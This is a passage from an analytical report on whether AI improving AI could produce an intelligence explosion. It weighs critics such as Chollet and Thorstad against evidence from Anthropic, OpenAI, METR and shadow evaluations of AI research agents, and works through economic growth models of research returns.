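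People also disagree about what the doubling means. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Ball suspects that human researchers usually specify the well-specified tasks, and he sees almost no evidence that AI plans and carries out the development of its own successors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose response appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. He also accepts that the pace could rise further. At twice the old pace, what used to be a year of progress still takes six months. The doubling counts against Naam's claim that nothing had sped up, but it is compatible with Lambert's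 forecast of rapid progress under human direction.

### Collective intelligence

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, published in *Science*, that every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new way of thinking together. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let people build on what earlier generations knew, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do what no member could do alone. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy. The three reject the idea that a single machine will improve itself to godlike intelligence.

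They find the same pattern within AI. In an earlier study, they and their colleagues observed that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, conduct something like a debate among several points of view. The researchers traced the models' advantage on hard problems to this debate by deliberately strengthening it. Training that rewarded only correct answers was enough to make the models debate in this way.

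They conclude from this that AI will become more powerful through richer societies of minds, which will include people. They call combinations of people and AI "centaurs", such as one person directing many agents, or many people and many agents working in shifting groups. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the problem, and combine the results. They want as much effort to go into institutions for such groups, with defined roles and checks on power, as into the agents themselves.

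Evans and colleagues give no date, and say that in a very real sense the explosion is "already here". They mean that people and machines have begun to think together in new ways, which could be true whether or not years of AI progress start to happen in months. They also don't imply that change will be slow. In Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, Agüera y Arcas warns that democracies, economies and legal systems "weren't built to absorb AI at the rate it's advancing".

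Their own experiment suggests the best reply, which is that if one model can hold a productive debate with itself, a society of minds does not need human members. The millions of AI researchers that Chan and colleagues imagine would also be a society, and it would be much faster without people in it. Evans and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that intelligence will come from one isolated mind, but weaker reasons to think that people will remain essential to the group. Another problem, from Naam's review, is that groups of agents have so far raised the difficulty of the problems AI can solve by less than this version of the view would suggest. Evans and colleagues could answer that today's groups are badly organised because almost nobody has applied a century of research on human teams to them.

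People might also stay involved in AI research as a safety measure. *Self-Improving AI* (2025) predicts that AI will eventually surpass people at everything, but recommends that the two do research together because autonomous self-improvement would be dangerous. On that view, collaboration lasts as long as companies and governments choose to protect it, even after AI could work faster alone.

### What would count against each version

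| Version | Timing | Observations that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow spread | Decades for large economic effects | Hospitals, courts and other cautious users rely on new AI methods within a year or two of their invention; productivity jumps across the economy |
| Progress with friction | Lambert: a few years of fast, roughly linear progress. Naam: no explosion soon | Each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last without more researchers or chips; AI discovers a new approach as important as reasoning models; larger groups of agents keep solving harder problems |
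| Collective intelligence | No date | Groups of AI agents do open-ended research as well without people as with them; one system working alone outperforms the best groups |

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If either prediction proved wrong, it would undermine their belief that people with good tools can keep up with AI, but not their account of how slowly technology spreads. The tests of that account could come too late to be useful, because an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory might be over before economists could measure its effect on productivity.

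Testing for friction is difficult because AI companies keep buying chips. Researchers can't observe a leading laboratory improving its models with a fixed supply of chips, so they have to estimate how much of each gain comes from added computing power, as METR tried to do at Anthropic.

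## The view that no explosion will happen

Few people who argue against an intelligence explosion say it is impossible. Some think AI will not match people for a long time, which would delay an explosion without preventing it. Others accept that AI might match people soon but doubt that Good's loop would then speed up, and only this second objection, if correct, could rule out an explosion.

### The complexity of the brain

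In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review. They argued against the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to surpass all human abilities by 2045, an event he called the singularity. Kurzweil reasoned that technological progress speeds up further progress. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), he predicted that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the then-current rate.

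Allen and Greaves answered that faster chips are useless without the right software. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they saw three ways to get it: understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. They expected none of these to succeed by 2045. They thought understanding the brain would take too long because of what they called the complexity brake. The more closely scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, so each advance makes the next one harder.

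Allen and Greaves, quoted in *Existential risk from AI*, supposed that a singularity "might one day occur" but thought it would be "a very long time coming". This is an objection to the first step of Good's argument, that people will build an ultraintelligent machine, and it applies only to the next few decades.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that engineers can scan and simulate a system they do not understand. He was right that understanding is unnecessary, but developers have not needed brain scans either. They made today's AI systems by training neural networks on enormous amounts of data, and still cannot fully explain how these networks work. This success has greatly weakened the complexity brake as an argument about brain science, though Allen and Greaves could still be right about 2045 for other reasons.

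AI itself might become harder to improve. In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (2023), the software engineer Steve Newman argued that the effort needed for each improvement might grow faster than the effort AI could supply, so that AI's ability would level off. He claimed only that this might happen, to show that an explosion does not follow automatically once AI can do research.

### Whether current methods are enough

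Other critics think today's AI methods cannot produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was AGI, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026).

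François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, has made the claim easier to test. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he compares skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building roads to new places. His ARC benchmarks give AI systems unfamiliar puzzles so that they cannot succeed by repeating what they have learned. When the article appeared, GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 scored 0 per cent on the second version, and o3, a system that could adapt while working on a problem, scored 1 to 2 per cent. Chollet (2025) said in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining, in which a model learns from a vast body of data, had "plateaued on true generalization".

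Results since then have gone against the critics. Chollet's third version, ARC-AGI-3, tests whether an AI system can explore an unfamiliar environment and work out its rules. People can solve every environment in it, but when it came out in March 2026 the best AI system scored about 0.5 per cent. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7 per cent when run with the foundation's standard software. With software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, it scored 99.9 per cent. The foundation did not claim that Astra was AGI, and a puzzle environment is much simpler than a research project. But the high scores are evidence that current systems can increasingly handle new problems, at least for anyone who took low ARC scores as evidence that they could not.

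Chollet might still be right about pretraining. Developers now also train models to reason through problems and to learn from their own attempts, and they build software that lets the models use tools. Pretraining could have reached its limit while these additions kept progress going. The claim that "current methods" are not enough is therefore hard to assess unless the people who make it say which methods they mean, and whether adding new training and tools to a model still counts as a current method.

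Even if LeCun is right, an explosion might only be delayed. Researchers could find a better method, and today's AI systems could help them by writing code and running experiments. AI also doesn't need to match people at everything to cause an explosion, as Aschenbrenner pointed out. LeCun's objection is serious if AI research depends on the ability that current systems lack. AI systems that could apply existing methods but not invent new ones would improve those methods until the gains ran out, and further progress would then depend on people having new ideas.

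Chollet seems to expect AGI eventually, since he has complained that progress towards it was delayed. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, revisits an older remark in which he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because the industry had concentrated too much on language models.

### Whether one mind could replace a civilisation

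In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet raises a more fundamental objection that, if correct, rules out an explosion at any date. He accepts that civilisation may eventually produce AI more intelligent than any one person. But he thinks such an AI could not build something better than itself, "no more than any of us can", because no individual designs an AI alone. Researchers depend on books, computers, mathematics and one another. Chollet therefore rejects Good's inference that a machine better than each person at every intellectual task could design better machines than people can.

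Eliezer Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded. They first disagree about whether general intelligence exists. Chollet cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. He concludes that all intelligence is specialised, just as an octopus's intelligence is specialised for being an octopus.

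Yudkowsky replies that the real world contains only some of the possible problems, and that most real problems have patterns. His example is predicting a coin that may be biased. A rule that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance is ideal for one coin and bad for most others. Laplace's rule of succession instead bases its estimate on past results. After M heads and N tails, it puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so after 150 heads and 75 tails it gives 151/227, or about 67 per cent. It works well for nearly any coin and loses little accuracy on a fair one. A person is more general still, and would notice a repeating sequence such as heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule would miss. The theorem applies only if every sequence is equally likely, in which case even a thousand heads in a row would be no reason to expect another.

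This answers the theorem well, but Chollet's argument about environments does not depend on the theorem. He points out that children who grow up without human culture do not develop human intelligence, and that "a smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape." He also argues that if intelligence resided mainly in the brain, people with exceptionally high IQs would gain exceptional power over the world, and they do not.

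Yudkowsky accepts that a mind needs experience, but says it doesn't follow that it needs a lot or that getting it takes long. His example is AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed centuries of human knowledge of the board game Go by playing against itself for three days. He also thinks highly intelligent people are a poor guide to what is possible, because Einstein's brain was not 100 times the size of other people's, or 10,000 times as fast. The comparison with Go is weaker than he suggests, because a computer can score a game instantly and perfectly, while testing a research idea often takes an expensive experiment.

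Language models have since produced evidence for both sides. Chollet's 2017 description of AI as "hyper specialized in extremely narrow tasks", such as playing Go or sorting images, no longer fits systems that can program, do mathematics and write essays. But these systems learned their abilities from what civilisation had written down, as Chollet's account of intelligence would suggest. Their training took only months, however, and the result can be copied, so a machine that needs human culture can get much of it without growing up among people. It still needs chips, experiments and any knowledge that nobody has recorded.

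Chollet's best evidence comes from the history of science. Science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and better-trained scientists, who make more discoveries. Yet he argues that progress has been roughly linear. Physics, for example, advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, although far more people were working on it. He blames bottlenecks, such as that scientists need longer training as knowledge accumulates and are harder to coordinate as their numbers grow.

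Yudkowsky largely agrees about recent science, but attributes the slowdown to bureaucracy and the limits of human brains. AI systems could avoid some of these problems, because a trained system can be copied with its knowledge intact, while every new scientist has to learn from scratch. He also objects that the world economy has grown exponentially despite its bottlenecks. This is a fair objection to Chollet's claim that self-improving systems cannot grow exponentially in practice, but steady exponential growth is not an explosion, and the record of science still shows that a feedback loop can run for a century without speeding up.

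The essay may not reflect Chollet's current view. He has since co-founded an AI laboratory, Ndea, which treats program synthesis (the automatic writing of programs to solve problems) as equal in importance to deep learning. According to the headline of Kowatek's *Forget Nvidia*, the company wants to build AI that keeps improving on its own with "no bottlenecks in sight", whereas Chollet wrote in 2017 that bottlenecks would "inevitably" appear. This ambition suggests that he now objects more to the industry's methods than to the idea of AI that improves itself, though it does not amount to a retraction.

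### Whether growth would continue

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) grants more than the other critics do, accepting for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to human intelligence. He disputes the proportionality thesis, the premise that Good left unstated. He argues that an explosion is improbable and that its defenders have not provided the strong evidence their claim needs, but he does not say that an explosion is physically impossible.

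Chalmers had invited this criticism in 2010, when he listed several structural obstacles to his own argument: there might be little room for intelligence above the human level, people might not be clever enough to start the sequence, or the gains might diminish. He called a failure of the proportionality thesis perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. Two years later, he was mildly disappointed that none of the 27 authors who commented on his paper in a special issue had focused on that objection.

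His own defence of the thesis was brief: even small differences in design ability between people seem to produce large differences in what they design, as when Alan Turing designed a computer and an average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that the returns would stay high through many rounds of improvement. He also argues that intelligence is different from the ability to design machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer.

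Thorstad then examines a more detailed argument from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom says that the speed at which an AI system's intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. If the system does all of the work itself, and its effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, then how its intelligence grows depends on how the difficulty changes. The table shows an invented case in which the system's intelligence would double in a year if it kept growing at its initial speed.

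| Difficulty as intelligence rises | Time to double | Time to reach 1,000 times the start |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion | 6 months | just under 12 months |
| Stays the same | about 8 months | 6.9 years |
| Rises in proportion | 12 months | 999 years |

Bostrom's most dramatic model uses the assumption in the top row, under which intelligence would become infinite after exactly a year. He based the assumption on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the transistor count on a chip, which he took to have required roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that economists have found an eighteenfold rise in the research effort behind each doubling, so doublings became harder to achieve. Transistor counts also don't measure intelligence. The count on the best chips grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

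He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains. If that is generally true, even exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

The problem with this argument is that it depends on the scale used to measure capability. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, with each 400-point lead multiplying a player's odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a plausible measure that does grow exponentially. METR's time horizon, published after his paper, is a reasonable candidate, although task length is not the same as intelligence and AI companies greatly increased their computing power over the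 same period. Capability could also grow exponentially while growing more slowly than computing power. If it rose with the square root of computing power, doubling computing power every year would still raise capability by 41 per cent a year.

METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, described in the previous section, is better evidence that the loop has some force. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) gives reasons to be cautious about the estimate, since Anthropic commissioned the report and it appeared less than two weeks before the company's planned stock market listing, for which Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Thorstad's objection to the Turing example also applies here. A faster year makes an explosion more plausible than it was when he wrote, but it does not show that the acceleration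 would continue.

His general warning about extrapolation is sound. A famous 1960 model extrapolated past growth and predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. In 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

### A ceiling is compatible with an explosion

Thorstad's conclusion is narrower than his title suggests. He rejects the hypothesis that growth will continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In Chalmers's version, they would be as far above the cleverest person as that person is above a mouse. An explosion as this report defines it requires only that years of progress happen in months. Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, so his case against a brief explosion is much weaker than his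 case against such prolonged growth.

Many arguments against an explosion show only that improvement must end somewhere, because of physical laws, scarce resources or a limit on how good algorithms can be. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky uses the phrase "bounded, therefore harmless" for the mistake of assuming that a process with limits can't be dangerous. A supernova, for example, is deadly even though its heat is finite.

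Whether a limit on algorithmic efficiency would prevent an explosion depends on how far away it is. In the accelerating case from the beginning of this report, the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. If efficiency could rise no more than 1,000-fold, progress would stop after about ten doublings. The last six would take about six weeks in total, compared with six years at the original pace. If efficiency could rise only fourfold, progress would stop after two doublings and 18 months, which would be too little to count as an explosion.

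Thorstad suggests that some algorithms and neural network designs may already be close to the best achievable, since people have worked on them for a long time. But the price of running language models has fallen steeply, and better chips explain only part of the fall, which would be surprising if the software had little room left to improve. People also studied Go for centuries and remained far below the best possible play. Neither example shows how much room for improvement remains in AI research as a whole.

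A limit on intelligence would not necessarily limit the pace of research. Even if no machine could be cleverer than the best human scientist, a company could still run thousands of copies of a machine that was equally clever, each working faster than a person. The limit would prevent an explosion only if something else, such as a shortage of chips or a rapid increase in the difficulty of new discoveries, made the extra copies and speed nearly useless.

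For similar reasons, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* describes the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but rapid changes in capability that would matter for safety as credible. The economics writer Noah Smith, introducing Naam's sceptical essay on his own blog, said he was agnostic about an explosion but expected the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" with or without one.

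## How much AI research AI does now

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that AI systems now write much of the code at the companies that build them. They disagree about how much of the remaining research AI does, and whether its help has made AI improve any faster. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which measure their own work and often use their own AI systems as judges. Outside researchers have run a few tests, with less favorable results.

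### Writing code and running experiments

In May 2026, Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the new code added to Anthropic's production software. Its share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run code itself. The true share is probably higher than the reported one, because Anthropic counts only the lines it can trace to Claude, and some of the rest came from automatic tools rather than people.

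The typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Some of the extra code also does work that people would have left undone. Anthropic gives the example of over 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026, which reduced one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer supervising Claude estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But the fixes were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time, since it would not otherwise have made them.

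AI does best at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The size of these gains depends on how inefficient the original code was, so real training runs have not become 52 times as fast. The comparison between models is still fair because they all start from the same code.

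Anthropic also had Claude agents research whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of zero meant the stronger model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 per cent meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 per cent in a week. The agents reached 97 per cent after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

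### How much of the work AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index, which covers the rest of research as well as writing code and running experiments. The index uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, from 0, where AI takes no part in a task, to 5, where AI does the whole task without people. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the upper levels and gives the figures used to calculate the shares below.

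| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | Nothing, or less than at level 3 | under 10% |
| 3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | about 65% |
| 4, "leads" | Most of a task from a general instruction, while a person supervises | 26% |
| 5 | The whole task, with no person involved | none |

The share at level 4 had been under 1 per cent in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI system at level 5 would notice a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use. Claude did not reach that level in any kind of work Anthropic measured.

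The company based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models for the rating. Models may rate their own contribution inaccurately. The records may also favour AI, because they fully document the tasks people give to agents but may omit researchers' reasons for choosing those tasks.

A moderate improvement could have caused the jump from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent, because the scale has only six levels and many tasks could have moved from just below the line between levels 3 and 4 to just above it. Research tasks also differ greatly in importance, so AI that leads a quarter of the work does not necessarily produce a quarter of the progress.

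*Research acceleration* (2026), the post in which OpenAI said it had an automated research intern, reports how much the company's agents run. Until June 2026, the agents worked fewer hours in total than the people in OpenAI's research organisation. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day that a person worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures don't measure how much the agents achieve.

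OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Stepping in could mean a one-line correction or a rescue, and the agents deserve much more credit if they needed only the correction. High-level planning remained a very small part of what the agents produced, even though researchers were using them more for every kind of work. The company's word "intern" is reasonable because the system does work that someone else has defined and needs help with the longer assignments.

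### Why longer tasks have become hard to measure

METR's time horizons are the best-known outside measure, and they go back far enough to show a trend. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then estimates how long a task must take people before an AI system's chance of success falls to 50 per cent. According to Anthropic, the trend looks the same at an 80 per cent success rate.

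This method needs tasks that are too hard for the model. If a model can do most of even the longest tasks, its chance of success never falls to 50 per cent within the set, and METR has to guess the task length at which it would. METR therefore considers values above 16 hours unreliable and gave only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview. To measure more capable models, it would need tasks that take people several days. Until it has them, this measure could miss a sudden acceleration in 2026.

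Even a reliable time horizon of several days would not show that AI can do several days of research. The tests need tasks with clear instructions and results, but a researcher often has to decide which question to ask and what would count as an answer.

### Giving agents a whole research question

A few developers have tested whether AI can do whole research projects by submitting AI-written papers to reviewers who did not know who had written them. In 2025, a workshop at one major AI conference would have accepted one of three papers by an AI system called AI Scientist-v2. This is weak evidence of research ability because reviewing is inconsistent. When NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many papers and report only those that are accepted.

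In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use a different method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They give an AI agent the main question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to grade the result. The agent cannot find the answer online, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

They did this with two papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how developers can control them. The other was about TabPFN, an AI model that makes predictions from tables of data, and how to detect when new data differ from the data for which its predictions are reliable. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, more credit for renting chips, and full internet access.

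| What the authors graded | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

The agents were good engineers. They repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. A person had to fix only one technical fault, which was in the software that ran the agents. Kirgis and colleagues asked their collaborators for predictions beforehand, and nine of the eleven who answered this question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The graders said the agents' first ideas resembled their own.

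The agents failed at deciding what to do with those ideas. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent tried a few ways of detecting unusual data in small experiments, found that they did not work, and concluded that no method of that kind would. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called that inference "a huge leap". Both agents used less than half of their credit for the model, although they could see how much was left.

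More surprisingly, the agents got good criticism. Each could send its draft to another copy of the model for review, and this reviewer never recommended acceptance across about fifteen rounds of revision. It found many of the flaws that the human graders later found, but it listed them among minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of designing better experiments.

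How soon this weakness disappears depends partly on whether AI reviewers can recognise good research. If they can, developers could use their verdicts to train better research agents, much as they already use automatic checks in mathematics and coding. Kirgis and colleagues cannot tell whether AI reviewers have this ability, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have given the same verdicts.

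Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written what they were reading, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped lead the project, are also the two main proponents of the view that AI will spread slowly, like earlier technologies. They have published the reviews and much of the agents' work so that others can check their conclusions. They repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They have not yet published results for newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.

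These results seem to contradict Anthropic's experiment, in which agents did far better than two human researchers. The difference is probably that Anthropic's agents had a score to improve, while the agents in the shadow evaluations did not. Anthropic describes its project as open-ended, but Kirgis and colleagues put it in the same category as tests with an automatic check, because the agents could always see whether a change had brought them closer to 100 per cent.

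Which result matters more for an intelligence explosion depends on how AI research usually advances. Anthropic thinks it advances mostly in small steps, which agents already handle well. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at the leading companies is open-ended research and how much is improving a known score. If most of it is improving a known score, AI could take over most of the work while still being unable to write a good paper.

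### How much faster researchers work

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what it would have been without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much output with the model. The company thinks the real figure was somewhat lower, because many employees may not have considered the question carefully.

There is good reason to distrust such estimates. In a randomised trial in 2025, METR had 16 experienced software developers do some of their tasks with AI tools and some without. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about the present, but there is no evidence that people have become better at judging their own speed. When Anthropic cited another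 staff survey in its risk report of February 2026, METR (2026) replied that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It cited problems with the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions, and the general difficulty of getting accurate answers.

Anthropic's estimate for its research as a whole is much lower than its employees' estimates for themselves. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The estimates could both be right, because survey respondents were thinking of the output of their own projects, while the company's research also depends on how quickly it can review code, train models and decide what to try next.

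### Whether progress has sped up

The best AI models are improving faster than before, but the speed-up began too early for AI's contribution to research to be the likely cause. By Epoch AI's figures, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 15 points a year since the spring of 2024, nearly twice as fast as in earlier years. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, the horizon now doubles every four months, compared with about every seven and a half months before. METR's own time horizon measurements show almost the same change. But in early 2025, many months after the index started to rise faster, Claude was still writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code.

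Since then, the share of code that Claude writes has risen to over 80 per cent, while the index has kept rising at roughly the same pace, from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Naam also finds no acceleration in OpenAI's record of real research tasks, although the company says success rates have generally risen. Seven months of results, judged by an AI classifier, are not enough to settle that disagreement.

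METR's October finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled is evidence to the contrary, but it covers only one company, while the Epoch Capabilities Index follows the best model from any company. The finding is also closer to Anthropic's August statement than it looks, because if the pace doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, as METR guessed, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast, slightly less than double.

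### How automation can rise while the trend stays the same

One reason is that the tasks AI does not lead still take time. Suppose the shares in Anthropic's index were shares of its research time. If the 26 per cent that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. If AI also doubled the speed of the tasks it collaborates on, research would be about 2.4 times as fast. The index could therefore reflect anything from a barely noticeable speed-up to more than a doubling, depending on how much AI helps with the work that people still direct.

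OpenAI expects this effect to grow. As agents take over the easier work, researchers spend more of their time on tasks that are hard to automate, and those tasks increasingly determine the pace of research. Anthropic already has more ideas and projects than its staff can pursue.

The other reason is that companies were expanding their research long before AI did much of it. They hired more researchers and bought more chips each year, and if discoveries were also getting harder, they needed this growth just to keep progress steady. If, for example, each year's progress takes twice as much effort as the last, a company that doubles its effort every year will improve its models at a constant pace. If agents supply part of that increase in place of new hires, AI's share of the work will rise quickly while the pace stays the same.

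A steady trend is weak evidence that AI contributes little, because progress might have slowed without it. Growth in output can also be weak evidence that AI contributes a lot, because it might have happened anyway. For example, OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any earlier month since the company began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power.

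To separate these effects, researchers would need information that only the companies have. Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of the feedback loop's strength using engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them. They would most like to know how fast algorithms are improving inside the laboratories, how much each company spends on staff, data and computing power for research, and what share of technical advances AI produces. That share would be a better measure than lines of code or agent-hours because it would measure discoveries rather than activity.

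Outsiders may soon be able to check at least some of this. In September, Anthropic planned to give independent evaluators access to its systems and data comparable to what its employees have, Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. By November, the company had begun working with them, according to Amodei.

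## Whether discoveries get harder faster than AI gets better at making them

Whether the loop of AI improving AI speeds up or slows down depends on which grows faster, the supply of AI researchers or the difficulty of the remaining discoveries. Economists have studied the same question in other industries for decades, and most estimates for AI use their methods.

### The condition for acceleration

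Cunningham and colleagues start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of improvement = constant × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for some researchers pursuing the same ideas. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make improvements twice as fast. At λ = 0.6, they would make them only about 1.5 times as fast.

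The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly discoveries get harder. If β were zero, a constant number of researchers could keep doubling efficiency at regular intervals forever. At β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency lowers its growth rate by about 30 per cent unless more researchers join.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

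growth rate = constant × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Since C is constant, growth speeds up as A rises only if λ is larger than β. The ratio λ/β equals the returns to research, r (doublings of efficiency per doubling of research effort), so r must exceed 1. Equivalently, the elasticity from the beginning of this report, which here equals 1 + λ − β, must exceed 1.

If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, the extra effort must exactly offset the extra difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Economists can therefore estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, without knowing λ or β separately.

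The table works through two cases, both with λ = 0.6.

| | r = 1.2 (β = 0.5) | r = 0.7 (β = 0.86) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of twice as many AI researchers on the growth rate | × 1.52 | × 1.52 |
| Effect of harder discoveries on the growth rate | × 0.71 | × 0.55 |
| Combined effect of one doubling of efficiency | × 1.07 | × 0.84 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the one before | about 93% | about 120% |
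| Time for ten doublings | about 7.5 times the first | about 25 times the first |

If r were 1.2, progress would sustain its own acceleration, but too slowly to count as an explosion. By one common estimate, efficiency has recently tripled about once a year, which means it has doubled every seven and a half months. At that constant pace, ten doublings would take 6.3 years. Starting from the same pace with r = 1.2, they would take 4.7 years, about a quarter less.

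How fast growth accelerates depends on the gap between λ and β as well as on their ratio. Chan and colleagues calculated that each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before, which requires λ to exceed β by about 0.4. In the first column of the table, the gap is only 0.1.

### Harder discoveries in other industries

Discoveries have become harder nearly everywhere economists have looked. Thorstad's figure against Bostrom, that doubling the density of computer chips takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. In the 2017 working paper, they found that it had fallen by about 6.8 per cent a year for chips and 5 per cent a year for crop yields, with a similar decline for treatments of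 cancer and heart disease. It had also fallen in more than 85 per cent of the firms they examined.

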